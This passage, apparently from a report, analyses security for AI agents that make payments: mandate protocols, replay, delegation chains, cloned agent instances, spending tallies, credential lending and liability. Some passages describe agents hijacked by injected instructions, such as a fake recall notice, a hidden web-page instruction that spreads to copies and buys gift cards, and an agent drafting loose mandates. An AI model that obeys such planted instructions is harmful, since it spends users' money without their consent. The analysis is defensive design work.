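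A compromise is to let the agent act alone on routine purchases and ask about unusual ones. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Provable Authority* for the products of their company, ChainIT. The agent needs no human approval within its permitted range, but a person must use a biometric check to approve each specific transaction that involves a new payee, a higher amount or an irreversible payment method. Ines's agent might reorder coffee beans freely but ask her before buying from an unfamiliar shop. That would stop many fraudulent shops, though not Coffee Corner, which she already uses.

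A hijacked agent could also attack earlier, when it drafts the mandate. It might propose a limit of 800 euros or leave out the list of shops. The trusted surface will display the draft accurately, but Ines has to read it closely to notice the problem.

### Attacks on the mandates themselves

An attacker can also go after the protocol, without persuading the agent of anything. *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of AP2, sorts such attacks by what the attacker wants. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) lists six goals:

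- making a payment without authorisation;
- altering the contents of a mandate;
- stretching its scope or reusing it;
- learning private details from it;
- denying a purchase that the user did authorise;
- blocking an authorised payment, for example by stalling the agent's tools.

Ines herself could be the attacker. She could let the agent buy the grinder and then claim that she never signed anything, which would be more likely to work if the shop had lost its copy of the mandate.

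Replay is a form of reuse. Suppose the agent signs a closed mandate for an 80-euro grinder, and somebody submits it to the payment firm twice. The signatures are valid both times. If the agent has spent nothing else this month, the amounts also fit:

80 + 80 = 160, which is less than 200

So a payment firm could keep a perfect running total and still pay twice. The firm has to check both that the purchase is in C and that it hasn't already accepted this particular mandate. A short lifetime helps somewhat, but software can send many copies in the five minutes that Mastercard's final layer lasts.

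An accidental repeat can also look like a replay. If an agent's request times out, the agent may send it again without knowing that the first one went through.

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) deals with replay and the use of mandates outside their intended context. It points out that AP2's signatures, key binding and expiry times protect a mandate's integrity and authenticity and limit how long it is valid, but that agents use mandates on their own, outside a continuing session with the user. A mandate with all of these protections can still be used more than once.

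AP2 has some defences. Before accepting an order, the shop must check that the closed mandate matches its latest checkout, which should stop anyone from moving a mandate to a different basket. The agent must not sign overlapping purchases under one open mandate, and AP2 suggests putting the agent's key behind ordinary code that checks each purchase before signing. But AP2 only allows payment firms to reject overlapping mandates and doesn't require it. Much of the protection against double spending therefore depends on software run by the agent's operator, whose systems would also be running a hijacked agent. It would be safer to require the payment firms to accept each closed mandate only once.

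*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) reports that earlier studies of AP2 used runtime analysis, simulation and adversarial testing to examine replay, redirected mandates, simultaneous requests and manipulated authorisation decisions. A simulation can show that an attack works against the protocol's rules, but not how often it would succeed against a real bank's servers.

Researchers have gone further with x402, a protocol that lets software pay for things on the web, often in digital currency. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* describes one study that found five attacks, some exploiting flaws in x402's design and others flaws in how developers had implemented it. In another, researchers ran large-scale tests on the services that process x402 payments, without access to their code. These results suggest that a sound specification may not be enough to prevent attacks,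 though they don't apply directly to AP2, which works differently.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* works from the specifications of several protocols. In formal analysis, researchers turn a protocol's rules into a mathematical model and check whether any sequence of messages breaks a property the protocol should have, such as "no payment without an approved order". This can find gaps that a human reader would miss. It wouldn't find the fake recall notice at Coffee Corner, because every message in that attack follows the rules.

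### When one agent hires another

Ines's agent might pass the search for a grinder to an agent that specialises in kitchen equipment, which might use a third agent to place the order. Each agent needs some authority, and none should be able to pass on more than it has.

Suppose Ines's mandate permits the set C₁, her agent grants the second agent C₂, and the second grants the third C₃. Each grant may only narrow the last:

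C₃ ⊆ C₂ ⊆ C₁

If C₁ has a limit of 80 euros and C₂ has a limit of 60, the third agent can't spend 70, even if somebody has signed a grant that permits it. The checker doesn't need to compare whole sets to enforce this. It can test the purchase against every grant in the chain and refuse it if it fails any of them:

p ∈ C₁ and p ∈ C₂ and p ∈ C₃

That is easy for amounts and dates but difficult for the rest. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well, but that no standard in use can verify a chain of several steps. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between agents.

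OAuth's token exchange standard can record a chain of agents by nesting each earlier agent's entry inside the next one's, so the shop sees the third agent, then the second, then the first. But under the standard, the shop should use only the current agent when deciding whether to allow the request. The earlier agents are listed for information, and the record doesn't include a signature from each of them.

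Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, sets out what a fuller check would need. The verifier looks at the credentials, proof that the sender controls the right keys, the ordered chain of grants, its own policy, and fresh information about revocations. It accepts the request only if everything passes. This is a conceptual design, but it gives a good idea of the work that even a small shop would face:

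- It would need a reason to trust whoever vouches for each agent's key, and three agents may come from three companies in three countries.
- It would need to know that nobody had revoked any of the grants. If one company's revocation service is down, the shop must refuse a possibly good order or take a risk.
- It would need to understand every limit. One agent's "kitchen equipment" may include a 75-euro knife, and another's may not.

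Agents with valid chains can also together spend more than Ines's total limit. Suppose her agent passes the search to three other agents and lets each spend the full 200 euros. Each grant stays within the one Ines gave, so all three chains are valid. If each agent checks only its own spending, together they can spend 600 euros.

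## When an agent is copied

The three agents that overspent Ines's budget could just as well have been three copies of one agent. An agent is largely a collection of files, and a copy may include:

- the model weights, which are the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model responds;
- the instructions, including what Ines has asked for and which tools the agent may use;
- the memory, such as the conversation so far and a list of past purchases;
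- any key, password or token that the agent stores as ordinary data.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that someone copying an agent can take only the weights, add the instructions, or include the agent's entire conversation. A thief who wants to spend Ines's money may not need the weights if the model runs on another company's servers, since the thief can open an account there too. The instructions, memory and key would probably fit on a cheap memory stick.

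Copying doesn't create a second Ines or a second 200 euros. It also doesn't duplicate a key that stays in protected hardware.

### Why a shop can't tell two copies apart

Suppose somebody makes an exact copy, B, of an instance, A. Both have the same software, memory and key. When Coffee Corner sends a message, the reply depends on that message, on what the instance has stored, and on some randomness, because AI models usually choose their words partly by chance. Let T be any test that the shop can run on the replies. Since A and B run the same program on the same data,

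P(A passes T) = P(B passes T)

If the shop sends a fresh number to sign, A and B both sign it correctly. If it asks what Ines bought in November, both can answer. Random differences in their answers don't help the shop tell them apart, because A might also answer the same question differently twice.

This argument makes some assumptions:

- The copy includes the key. If the key is in hardware that B can't reach, B can't sign.
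- The shop sees only messages. An unfamiliar network address or an attestation report from the server might give B away.
- A and B still have the same memory. They drift apart as soon as they do different things, but the shop can use this only if it has a record of what A did.

The last assumption is the easiest for a bank to break. The bank can give an instance something new to remember at each contact and ask for it at the next.

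### Which copies cause trouble

Some copies are lawful. For example, the operator might start forty instances to search forty shops at once. Arbel and colleagues mention that the model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents. All forty of Ines's instances act for her under her mandate, so a shop that traces an order to her has found the right person. The danger is that the instances together spend too much.

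Restoring an agent from a backup can cause trouble even if nobody meant to copy it. Suppose the agent buys an 80-euro grinder at 9 a.m. and its server fails at noon. The operator restores files saved at 6 a.m., and the agent, which has no record of the purchase, orders another grinder. If the agent was also tracking its own spending, its total is now 80 euros too low.

If one of the operator's contractors takes the files home without permission and starts a copy there, its orders lead back to Ines, who knows nothing about them. The shop can't tell this copy from the forty lawful ones. Even a perfect test for copying wouldn't identify theft, because the shop would also need to know which copies Ines or the operator had allowed.

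Copies also inherit the original's problems. If an agent has a malicious instruction from a web page in its memory when the operator copies it, every copy starts with that instruction.

### How payment cards dealt with cloning

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds fixed data, including the card number and expiry date. A criminal with a cheap reader can copy the data to a blank card, and a shop's terminal can't distinguish the copy from the original. This is the same problem as with A and B.

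Chip cards changed this in two ways. The chip has a secret key that it never gives out, and it uses the key to calculate a new code for each payment. It also has a counter that goes up by one each time. In simplified form,

code = F(card's key, amount, terminal's random number, counter)

A criminal who records one of these codes can't use it for another payment, just as with the codes from Ines's phone. Extracting the key would normally require an expensive attack on the chip. If someone managed it, the counter could still expose the clone. Suppose the counter on Ines's card is at 57 when a criminal clones the card. The clone makes two payments, numbered 58 and 59. When Ines next uses her own card, it sends 58, a number her bank has already received. The bank knows that something is wrong, but not which card is genuine.

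A secret key only partly solves the problem for software. Ordinary software cannot hide a key from someone who can copy all of its files and memory. Keeping the key in separate hardware prevents it from being copied, but forty copies of the agent on the operator's servers may still all have permission to use it.

The counter works better because the bank keeps the record and an agent's software can't reset it. Many login systems already do something similar with refresh tokens, which an application exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called refresh token rotation. Each time an agent uses its refresh token, the server issues a new one and cancels the old one. If a thief copies token 12 and uses it first, the thief gets token 13. When the agent later presents token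 12, the server detects the reuse. It has no way to identify which of them is the thief, so it cancels token 13 as well, and Ines has to log in again.

Token rotation has two weaknesses. If Ines has stopped using the agent, nobody presents the old token and the thief can carry on. Lawful copies can also be mistaken for stolen ones. *The Rotating Token Race*, by SAM, a platform that runs AI coding agents, describes a case where a SAM user started two sessions on one project. Both sessions used the same login and needed to refresh it. With rotation, whichever session refreshes second with the old token looks like a thief.

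### What forty copies can spend

Suppose forty copies share Ines's mandate and each keeps its own tally. Each can spend 200 euros before it stops:

40 × 200 = 8,000 euros

If a single payment firm keeps the tally for all of them, the most they can spend is 200 euros, however many there are.

Revoking the mandate reduces the first figure only if it happens quickly. Let N be the number of copies, L the limit that each copy applies locally, s the amount each can spend per minute, and t the number of minutes until revocation takes effect. Then

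exposure ≤ N × min(L, s × t)

If each copy spends 20 euros a minute and revocation takes 15 minutes, a copy has time to spend 300 euros, but its local limit stops it at 200:

40 × min(200, 300) = 40 × 200 = 8,000 euros

So revocation saves nothing, because every copy reached its limit after ten minutes. The table shows what faster revocation would do.

| Where the tally is kept | Time to revocation | Maximum exposure |
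|---|---|---|
| In each copy | 15 minutes | 8,000 euros |
| In each copy | 5 minutes | 4,000 euros |
| In each copy | 1 minute | 800 euros |
| At one payment firm | Any of these | 200 euros |

Exposure is the most that the copies could spend, so the actual loss may be much smaller. But the formula treats N as known, and a thief can choose N. With local tallies, the thief can spend more by starting more copies, until Ines's balance or some other limit at her bank stops the payments.

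The bank can keep the central tally if the agent has its own card and makes every purchase with it. If her mandate also works at a second payment firm and the two firms don't compare totals, each keeps only a local tally and the exposure is 400 euros.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates similar bounds on how many operations an agent can perform after somebody revokes its credential. In one simulation, an agent performed 100 operations per time step. A credential that remained valid for 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorised operations, while one that the agent had to renew every 50 operations allowed only 50. These results follow from the formulas, since the simulated agent worked at a constant speed. In a second simulation, with slower agents in a chain of delegation, credentials with an operation limit did no better than those with a time limit, allowing an average of 32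 unauthorised operations against 30. Limiting the number of operations therefore seems most useful for fast agents.

Payments need a limit in euros as well as a limit on the number of operations, since fifty purchases at 80 euros each would come to 4,000 euros. The limit of 50 applies to each credential separately, so forty copies with their own credentials could make 2,000 purchases. If the agent's own software does the counting, even copies that share one credential might each be able to make 50 purchases.

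### Keeping one total when copies act at once

A central tally can still fail if two copies use it at the same time. Suppose Ines has 100 euros left and two copies each try to buy an 80-euro grinder. If the payment firm's software reads the balance first and subtracts the price later, it may read 100 for both requests before subtracting either price. Both purchases then go through, and Ines spends 160 euros.

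Atomic reservation solves this problem. The software checks the balance and sets the money aside in one step that no other request can interrupt. The Authority Protocol, ChainIT's design for payments by people and agents, works this way. Blackburn and colleagues give the example of two requests for $4,000 each that arrive together when only $5,000 of an agent's monthly limit remains. The ledger handles them one after the other, so only the first succeeds.

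The protocol combines this with single-use grants. For a routine payment, it goes roughly like this:

1. The agent proposes one exact payment, including the payee and the amount.
2. The system checks the agent's authority and reserves the money.
3. It issues a credential for that payment alone, valid for seconds or minutes.
4. The software that connects to the bank or card network compares the credential with the actual payment instruction, marks it as used and submits the payment.

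A copy that presents the same credential again gets nothing. If the connection fails after the fourth step, the system has to check whether the payment went through before it tries again. This check should also prevent a restarted agent from paying twice.

This approach has drawbacks. The ledger must be available for every purchase, so an outage stops all forty copies. Reserved money can't be used for anything else, so a faulty copy could buy nothing and still tie up Ines's whole allowance until its reservations expired. Banks and card networks don't generally accept ChainIT's credentials, so somebody has to build and run a connection to them, and payments made outside that connection aren't checked against the ledger. Blackburn and colleagues illustrate their design with invented scenarios, which don't show how it would handle a million shoppers on Black Friday.

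### Separate credentials, short lifetimes and revocation

A shared tally limits the loss but doesn't show which copy placed an order. To make each order traceable, the operator can give every copy its own credential, with a unique identifier like the one in South and colleagues' scheme. The bank could then cut off one misbehaving copy and leave the other 39 running.

The operator has to set up forty credentials instead of one and keep track of them all. If it also divides the budget equally, each copy gets

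200 / 40 = 5 euros

and none of them can buy a grinder. It makes more sense for the copies to have separate credentials but draw on the same total. Separate credentials also don't prevent copying. As Otsuka and colleagues note, nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without tying it to hardware, because a thief can copy an instance together with its personal credential.

Short token lifetimes limit how long a copy can keep acting after somebody notices the problem. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes. The agent must keep renewing them, and renewal fails once somebody revokes its authority. A copy that spends 20 euros a minute could still spend up to 100 euros before its last token expires. Until the revocation, a stolen copy can renew its token as easily as the original can,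 so a short lifetime doesn't help Ines before somebody notices the theft.

The alternative is to check with a central service at every purchase. This slows each transaction, especially if the service has to go through a long chain of grants. But a token that shops can verify entirely offline is very hard or even impossible to revoke. For Ines's grinder, the online check is probably worth the delay. A card payment normally involves a message to her bank anyway, and she is asleep during the purchase, so she is unlikely to notice another fraction of a second.

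Revoking a mandate may also leave some of its effects in place. Suppose Ines withdraws hers after one copy has exchanged it for a token at a shop and another has queued an order that no longer depends on it. The token and the order may both remain active. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes tracking everything derived from the original authority. Its protocol counts any token or job as still open, or unknown, until there is evidence that it has ended. By that standard, the bank shouldn't tell Ines that her agents have stopped spending just because it has cancelled her mandate.

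### Giving each instance an identifier

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an identifier for each instance of an AI system. They define an instance roughly as one user and one history of interaction, such as a single chat session. All instances of a system would share the first part of the identifier, and the second part would be unique to each instance. The identifier could come with other information, including past incidents and links to related instances. They think IDs are most justified where an AI system can have a large impact, for example by making financial transactions.

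They also suggest what to do when people copy or combine instances.

| What happens | What Chan and colleagues suggest | Example with Ines's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody reloads a saved instance | Keep the old ID | The operator restores a backup |
| One instance splits into branches | Give each branch a new ID, linked to the original's | Forty copies search forty shops |
| Several instances combine into a new one | Give it a new ID, linked to those it came from | The copies pool what they found |

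The links could help in an investigation. If one of the forty copies starts buying gift cards because of a hidden instruction, the operator can follow the links to the other copies and check their memory for the same instruction.

But the operator has to assign the IDs correctly, and a computer reloads an instance in much the same way as it creates a branch, by loading a saved state. If the operator restores a backup, wrongly believing that the original has stopped, two running instances will have the same ID. A user can also paste an old conversation into a new session, which creates something very like a copy but with no link to the original.

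Someone who steals a copy of an agent has no reason to request a new ID for it. Chan and colleagues use the term "instance spoofing" for an attacker using somebody else's ID for their own instances, and suggest verifiably binding the ID to the instance's outputs. That should work against an attacker who knows only the ID, but a stolen copy that includes the key used to sign outputs will also pass the check. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too much on weak IDs could lead to false accusations against innocent users, and that investigators probably shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

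### Is there a "same agent" to identify?

Suppose Ines keeps her agent for three years, and in that time the operator replaces the model twice, rewrites the instructions and deletes most of the old conversations. It is hard to say whether this is still the agent she started with. If the operator then makes two copies, each with half the remaining memory, it is even harder to say which is the original.

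Arbel and colleagues discuss such cases and distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity links each of an AI's actions to a human principal. "Thick" identity picks out lasting agents with stable and coherent goals. Such an agent might not correspond to any one model or instance, since several instances may pursue the same goal together. The agent is also hard to recognise from outside, because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

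They think the law will eventually need thick identity, because people can't fully control what their agents do. They expect that the law will have to deter agents directly, and a penalty that falls on the wrong agent won't deter the one responsible. They may be right about agents that run for years with little supervision, but a shop that wants payment for a coffee grinder needs only thin identity.

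Counting AI systems is also a problem outside payments. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers counting individual systems, but notes that this is difficult when people can clone or fork them. It also considers counting the computation they perform instead. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) imagines an AI that is one individual on Monday, a thousand on Tuesday and one again on Wednesday, and asks how many votes it should get.

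A bank faces the easier question of how many allowances such an agent should get. If the allowance belongs to Ines's mandate, the answer is one on all three days. The bank can register a key, attach a budget to it and record that both belong to Ines, without deciding how many agents there are or whether today's agent is the same as last week's.

Arbel and colleagues propose a solution with a similar structure. They would create a new kind of company, the "A-corp", that AIs run and identifiable humans own. It would hold its own assets, and every action it took would need its digital certificate. The AIs running it could copy themselves or disappear without changing who owned the company or how much money it had. But the certificate is also data, so somebody could copy it unless the company kept it in hardware.

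## When credentials are lent, sold or stolen

Hardware can prevent a thief from copying Ines's key, but it can't prevent Ines from letting somebody else use it. Whether her credentials are stolen or rented out, Coffee Corner receives an order with valid signatures and her name on it. Ines has every reason to call her bank if a thief uses her credentials and she loses money, but to keep quiet if she is renting them to a stranger for 50 euros a month.

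Banks design most payment security to prevent theft. They assume the customer wants to keep other people out of her account, so their checks are much weaker when she is helping someone else use it.

| Check | What a thief has to do | What happens if Ines is helping |
|---|---|---|
| Password or PIN | Steal it or guess it | She tells them |
| Fingerprint on her phone | Fool the sensor or add another fingerprint | She touches the sensor herself |
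| Key in protected hardware | Take the phone and unlock it | She keeps the phone and approves what they ask for |
| Call from the bank about an odd payment | Impersonate her | She says the payment is hers |

Lending isn't wrong in itself. UPI Circle lets relatives spend from one account, and a mandate lends an agent part of Ines's authority. The bank can see these arrangements and set limits for them, which it can't do when a customer hides that somebody else is acting.

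Hidden lending is also harder to discover than theft. Ines will probably notice 80 missing euros and ask her bank to revoke the stolen credential. A customer who earns money by lending hers won't complain, so the bank has to find out on its own.

### Money mules

A money mule lets somebody else move money through their bank account, usually for a commission. The Irish Times' *More than €7m laundered through money mule accounts in 12 months* (2026) reports figures from FraudSMART, the Irish banks' fraud-awareness programme. Criminals laundered more than 7 million euros through mule accounts in a year, and the true total is probably higher because the banks can only count the money they trace. Almost half of young adults said that somebody had asked to use their account, and a significant share of people aged 18 to 34 would consider agreeing.

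India's figures are much larger. According to ANI's *India mule accounts surge in fraud schemes* (2026), the government's cybercrime centre has identified about 2.7 million mule accounts and prevented 95 billion rupees of fraud, or about 35,000 rupees (roughly 350 euros) per account. The total probably includes both people who rented out their accounts and people whose documents were stolen. ANI also reports that fraudsters have moved from foreign to Indian accounts since crackdowns on scam centres in South-East Asia, so stricter enforcement in one place may shift some of the demand for mules elsewhere.

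Criminals who move money through other people's accounts often recruit people who need money. Kahan (2026), in *רוצים לעשות 4,000 שקל ביום מהבית?* ("Want to make 4,000 shekels a day from home?"), describes how criminals in Israel approach students, recently discharged soldiers and people in financial distress. They send gambling and drug money to the recruit's account and offer a commission for passing it on.

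The bank's due diligence file on a mule can be entirely correct, as it would be if Ines rented out her account.

### Resold access to AI models

AI companies have a similar problem. Customers' software sends requests to a model using a key, which the company's records link to an account. When a reseller uses its own keys to serve strangers, the account no longer identifies the real user.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers that bypass AI companies' regional restrictions and don't disclose how they get access. They found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers even though the AI companies' terms forbid reselling keys. Individuals without transparent identity information ran 15 of the services, so an AI company that traced a request to one of them might be unable to identify the user or the reseller.

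Buyers don't always know what they are getting either. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models offered by three of the services by comparing their answers with patterns characteristic of the official versions. Eleven failed, and some appeared to be different models sold under a better-known name.

Resellers can also spread their traffic over a great many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using its model Claude to train their own models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges:

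16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account

A figure like that may not look unusual for a single customer. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed this traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, says it traced them through internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and similar technical evidence. In one campaign, shared payment methods and coordinated timing helped show that the accounts were connected. Anthropic doesn't list the names on the accounts as evidence.

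Criminals use resold access too. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency said attacks had become cheaper largely because hacking software was widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

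That statement doesn't distinguish resold access from open models, which anyone can download and run without an account, so it doesn't show how many of the attacks a ban on lending would have prevented, even if AI companies enforced it perfectly. Some attackers would presumably switch to open models.

### Lending a key that never leaves the phone

Device binding prevents Ines from giving her key away, but a borrower only needs her to approve the purchase. Her phone shows the right amount and shop, she agrees to both, and the hardware signs. All the evidence that reaches her bank is true, but it doesn't show whose idea the purchase was or who will end up with the grinder.

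A stricter version of the same check wouldn't help much, because a willing customer could provide better hardware, a fresh attestation and a third factor if the bank demanded them. The checks would correctly establish that she took part.

Lending by hand has a limit, because Ines has to be awake and look at every request. If each approval takes half a minute and she spends an hour a day on them, she can approve 120 requests a day. She may also get bored, or nervous about what she is approving.

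An agent removes most of that limit. Ines signs a mandate on 1 December, and the agent can take requests from strangers at any hour until the end of the month. Serving one more person takes almost no extra effort, and an order from a data centre at 3 a.m. no longer stands out.

The mandate still caps the spending at 200 euros, provided that one firm keeps the total. But somebody who gathered 10,000 such mandates could spend

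10,000 × 200 = 2,000,000 euros a month

without exceeding any customer's limit. A limit in euros also does little for credentials that give access to something other than money, such as an AI model or a members' forum.

### Tying a credential to something valuable

Cryptographers have tried to discourage lending by putting something else the holder owns at risk. *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2001) deals with credentials that prove a fact about someone without revealing who they are. A holder could lend such a credential with little fear of getting caught, so Camenisch and Lysyanskaya wanted a deterrent that didn't depend on catching the lender.

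They describe two ways to do this. Let x be the secret key behind the holder's credentials.

- The system publishes an encrypted copy of a valuable outside secret, such as the key to her bank account, which anyone who has x can open. If she gives x to a friend, the friend can empty her account.
- The system publishes what is needed to use all her other credentials, again encrypted so that x opens it. A friend who gets x for one credential can use all of them and in effect take over her identity.

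Camenisch and Lysyanskaya introduced the "all-or-nothing" version, in which x opens every credential, because a sufficiently valuable outside key doesn't always exist. This version can also be combined with the one that uses an outside key.

They also designed a penalty for using a one-time credential twice. Each time, the checker sends a random number c, and the holder has to reply with

r = c × x + s

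where s is a second secret that stays the same for that credential. One reply doesn't reveal x, because s hides it. With two replies, the checker can subtract one from the other and s disappears. In a toy example with x = 7 and s = 5, the challenges 3 and 10 produce the replies 26 and 75:

x = (75 − 26) / (10 − 3) = 7

The checker now has the holder's secret key. This penalty, together with either of the methods above, gives the holder a strong reason not to use the credential twice. But it could be harsh on agents. If a server fault made an agent restart from a backup and repeat a payment, the agent would expose Ines's key.

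*How to Keep a Secret* (Kiayias and Tang, 2013) extended the general idea to encryption, signatures and identification. Its schemes hide private data in a key so that others can recover the data if the holder shares the key.

None of these schemes reliably stops a holder who keeps her key, x, and answers requests for the borrower. She never hands over x, so the borrower can't use it to open anything. Storing the key in her phone's hardware makes this even easier for her, because she can't hand it over.

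The penalty also falls on victims of theft, because in an all-or-nothing system a thief who steals x gets everything at once. Ines also has a good reason to share some authority, since she wants an agent to shop for her. For this she needs a separate key with narrow limits, but anyone who borrows that key is bound by the same limits, so she has little to lose by lending it.

### Checking the holder again and again

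A bank could ask for a fingerprint or face scan at every purchase instead of once a month. This would stop many thieves and make it harder to sell a credential outright, because the buyer would have to go back to the seller for each purchase.

Repeated checks do less against rental, because a holder who is still involved can pass each one in a few seconds. Each check shows only that she is present. The checks do help somewhat, since they again limit how many strangers she can serve, but they would also require Ines to wake up and pass one for every grinder bought at 3 a.m.

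ChainIT's compromise is to require a biometric check only for unusual payments. This keeps the agent useful, but it also lets someone using borrowed credentials make routine purchases.

### Hardware that rents out a key

For a long time, lending a key was risky for both sides. A borrower with a copy could take everything the key controlled, and an owner who kept a copy could interfere with whatever the borrower had paid for. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) showed how protected hardware can remove both risks.

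They built a cryptocurrency wallet in which the hardware creates the key and nobody, including the owner, ever sees it. A rule decides who may get a signature on which message. They write the rule as a function Γ that gives 1 for yes and 0 for no. With Ines as the owner and a tenant who pays her, it might look like this:

Γ(tenant, order for up to 80 euros) = 1

Γ(tenant, transfer of Ines's savings) = 0

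Γ(Ines, order for up to 80 euros) = 0, until the rental ends

The tenant can't steal from Ines, and she can't spend what the tenant has rented. Outsiders see ordinary signatures from one key. This is close to what a good mandate does for an agent, and both could use much of the same technology. The main difference is that a mandate discloses the arrangement to whoever checks it.

Austgen and colleagues tested this on a "soulbound" token, a digital certificate meant to stay with one person permanently. The company Flashbots had issued such tokens to its employees and agreed to send one to a wallet of this kind. The researchers could then have rented out access to it, but gave the key to a real employee instead. The test shows that such rentals are possible but doesn't show that a market for them exists. The analysis also assumes that secrets stored in the hardware can't be extracted, which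 attacks such as TEE.fail have called into question.

*Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a countermeasure called a proof of complete knowledge. An ordinary proof of possession shows that the holder can get a signature, perhaps through hardware that restricts her. A proof of complete knowledge shows that someone has had access to the whole key, so no rule can restrict its use any more. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) explains that a rental wallet can't provide this proof because, if the key could ever leak to an eavesdropper, the wallet could no longer guarantee anything to a tenant.

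Kelkar and colleagues built two versions. In one, protected hardware runs a small program that reveals the key to its user and signs a statement saying so. In the other, the prover has to solve a puzzle quickly using a Bitcoin-mining chip. The chip accepts only unencrypted input, so anyone with access to it can work out the key from that input. They used an old mining machine that cost about $100.

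Few bank customers own a mining machine, but *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) could let people use ordinary computers. It makes the prover do the calculations one after another, which requires far fewer of them. Another version needs a lot of memory, which makes it harder to run inside protected hardware.

As its inventors acknowledge, the proof shows that some entity has full control of the key, but not that this entity is Ines. They think this is enough to deter vote-selling, because a voter won't accept a bribe if doing so exposes a key that also controls her money. The deterrent would be weak for a key that controls only an agent's 200 euros.

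The proof is also less useful for shopping than for voting. Somebody who buys a vote wants a guarantee, since the voter could take the money and vote as she likes, and the proof takes that guarantee away. Somebody who borrows Ines's credentials to buy a grinder may not need a guarantee, because they can wait for the grinder to arrive before paying her.

A proof of complete knowledge also conflicts with device binding. A bank wants a key that never leaves the phone's hardware, while the proof requires the key to be available outside such protection. A bank that asked for the proof would make keys harder to rent out through secure hardware but easier to steal, which seems a bad trade for most customers.

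### Deposits

A deposit puts the holder's money at risk directly. Kelkar and colleagues mention deposits as a practical disincentive to sharing keys in a scheme against vote-buying. Suppose Ines can earn a rent R each month by lending her credentials, and has a monthly chance q of getting caught and losing a deposit D. If she cares only about the money, lending doesn't pay when

q × D > R

With a rent of 50 euros and a 5% chance of getting caught, the deposit has to be more than

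50 / 0.05 = 1,000 euros

That is five months of her agent's allowance. If her agent serves ten strangers who each pay 50 euros, and the chance of getting caught stays the same, the deposit must exceed 10,000 euros. Serving more people would probably raise that chance, but few honest customers could afford even the smaller sum. A criminal group could, and it might pay the deposit for the people whose accounts it rents.

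Locking up the money doesn't entirely solve this. Austgen and colleagues show that their wallet lets people secretly sell digital tokens that are supposed to be locked, so the named holder may have nothing left to lose.

The bank also has to decide when to take the deposit. If it does so whenever somebody else has used the credential, people whose credentials were stolen will also lose their deposits. If it exempts victims of theft, people who lend their credentials will claim they were stolen, and the signatures will look the same in both cases.

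### Holding the named person liable

A shop may not need to prevent lending. If Ines lends her car to a friend who parks it illegally, she may still be fined, and she can decide whether to ask the friend for the money. A mandate could work the same way. If Ines were responsible for every purchase made under hers, the shop could charge her without finding out who gave the orders. She would also have a reason to choose carefully whom she lends it to, or not to lend it.

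The law decides how much of a loss a customer has to bear, but even full liability is worth only what somebody can collect:

expected recovery = chance of reaching the holder × the smaller of the loss and what the holder can pay

Liability would work fairly well for Ines, who has a salary, an address that her bank has verified and a limit of 200 euros. Now suppose somebody else's credentials cause a loss of 8,000 euros. The holder has 300 euros, and the chance of reaching them is 50%:

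0.5 × 300 = 150 euros

A credential holder can't pay more just because the loss is larger. The students and people in financial distress whom Kahan describes are attractive to recruiters because they have little money, which also makes them poor guarantors.

Liability also can't deter people who don't know they are doing anything wrong. In October 2026, Oleg Korniev pleaded guilty in a US court to charges over a network that used more than 15,000 unwitting money mules (Reddick, 2026, *Leader of vast money mule operation that laundered cybercriminal proceeds pleads guilty*). The network advertised jobs at fake companies, gave applicants an employment test and a contract, and told them their job was to receive money and send it on to legitimate firms abroad. Other people lend their accounts because a partner or an employer forces them to, and making them pay would punish the victim instead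 of the person who forced them.

Distance makes collection even harder. Korniev's network operated from 2007 to 2014, and the police arrested him in North Carolina nearly nine years after his indictment. According to Reddick, the network laundered at least $10 million. That sum may justify such a long pursuit, but a shop with a claim for an 80-euro grinder would give up much sooner.

If an account holder is invented, nobody can be pursued for what the account does. The network with 20,000 fraudulent accounts could lose one without much trouble, and Anthropic would have no real person to bill. A company could make invented customers harder to create by requiring customers to pay for each account from a bank account whose owner has passed due diligence. But this would also give resellers a reason to rent accounts from real people.

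## Who answers when the agent gets it wrong

A credential gives an investigator a name and some evidence, but law and contracts determine who bears the loss. Often it is someone other than the person named, even when that person is real and has the money to pay. If a thief uses Ines's card, every record leads to her, but her bank usually pays.

Several sets of rules can apply to one 80-euro purchase. Payment law divides losses between Ines and her bank, and the card network's rules divide them between her bank and the shop's acquirer. Consumer law and her contracts with the shop and the agent's operator determine what each of them owes her.

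### Payments the customer didn't authorise

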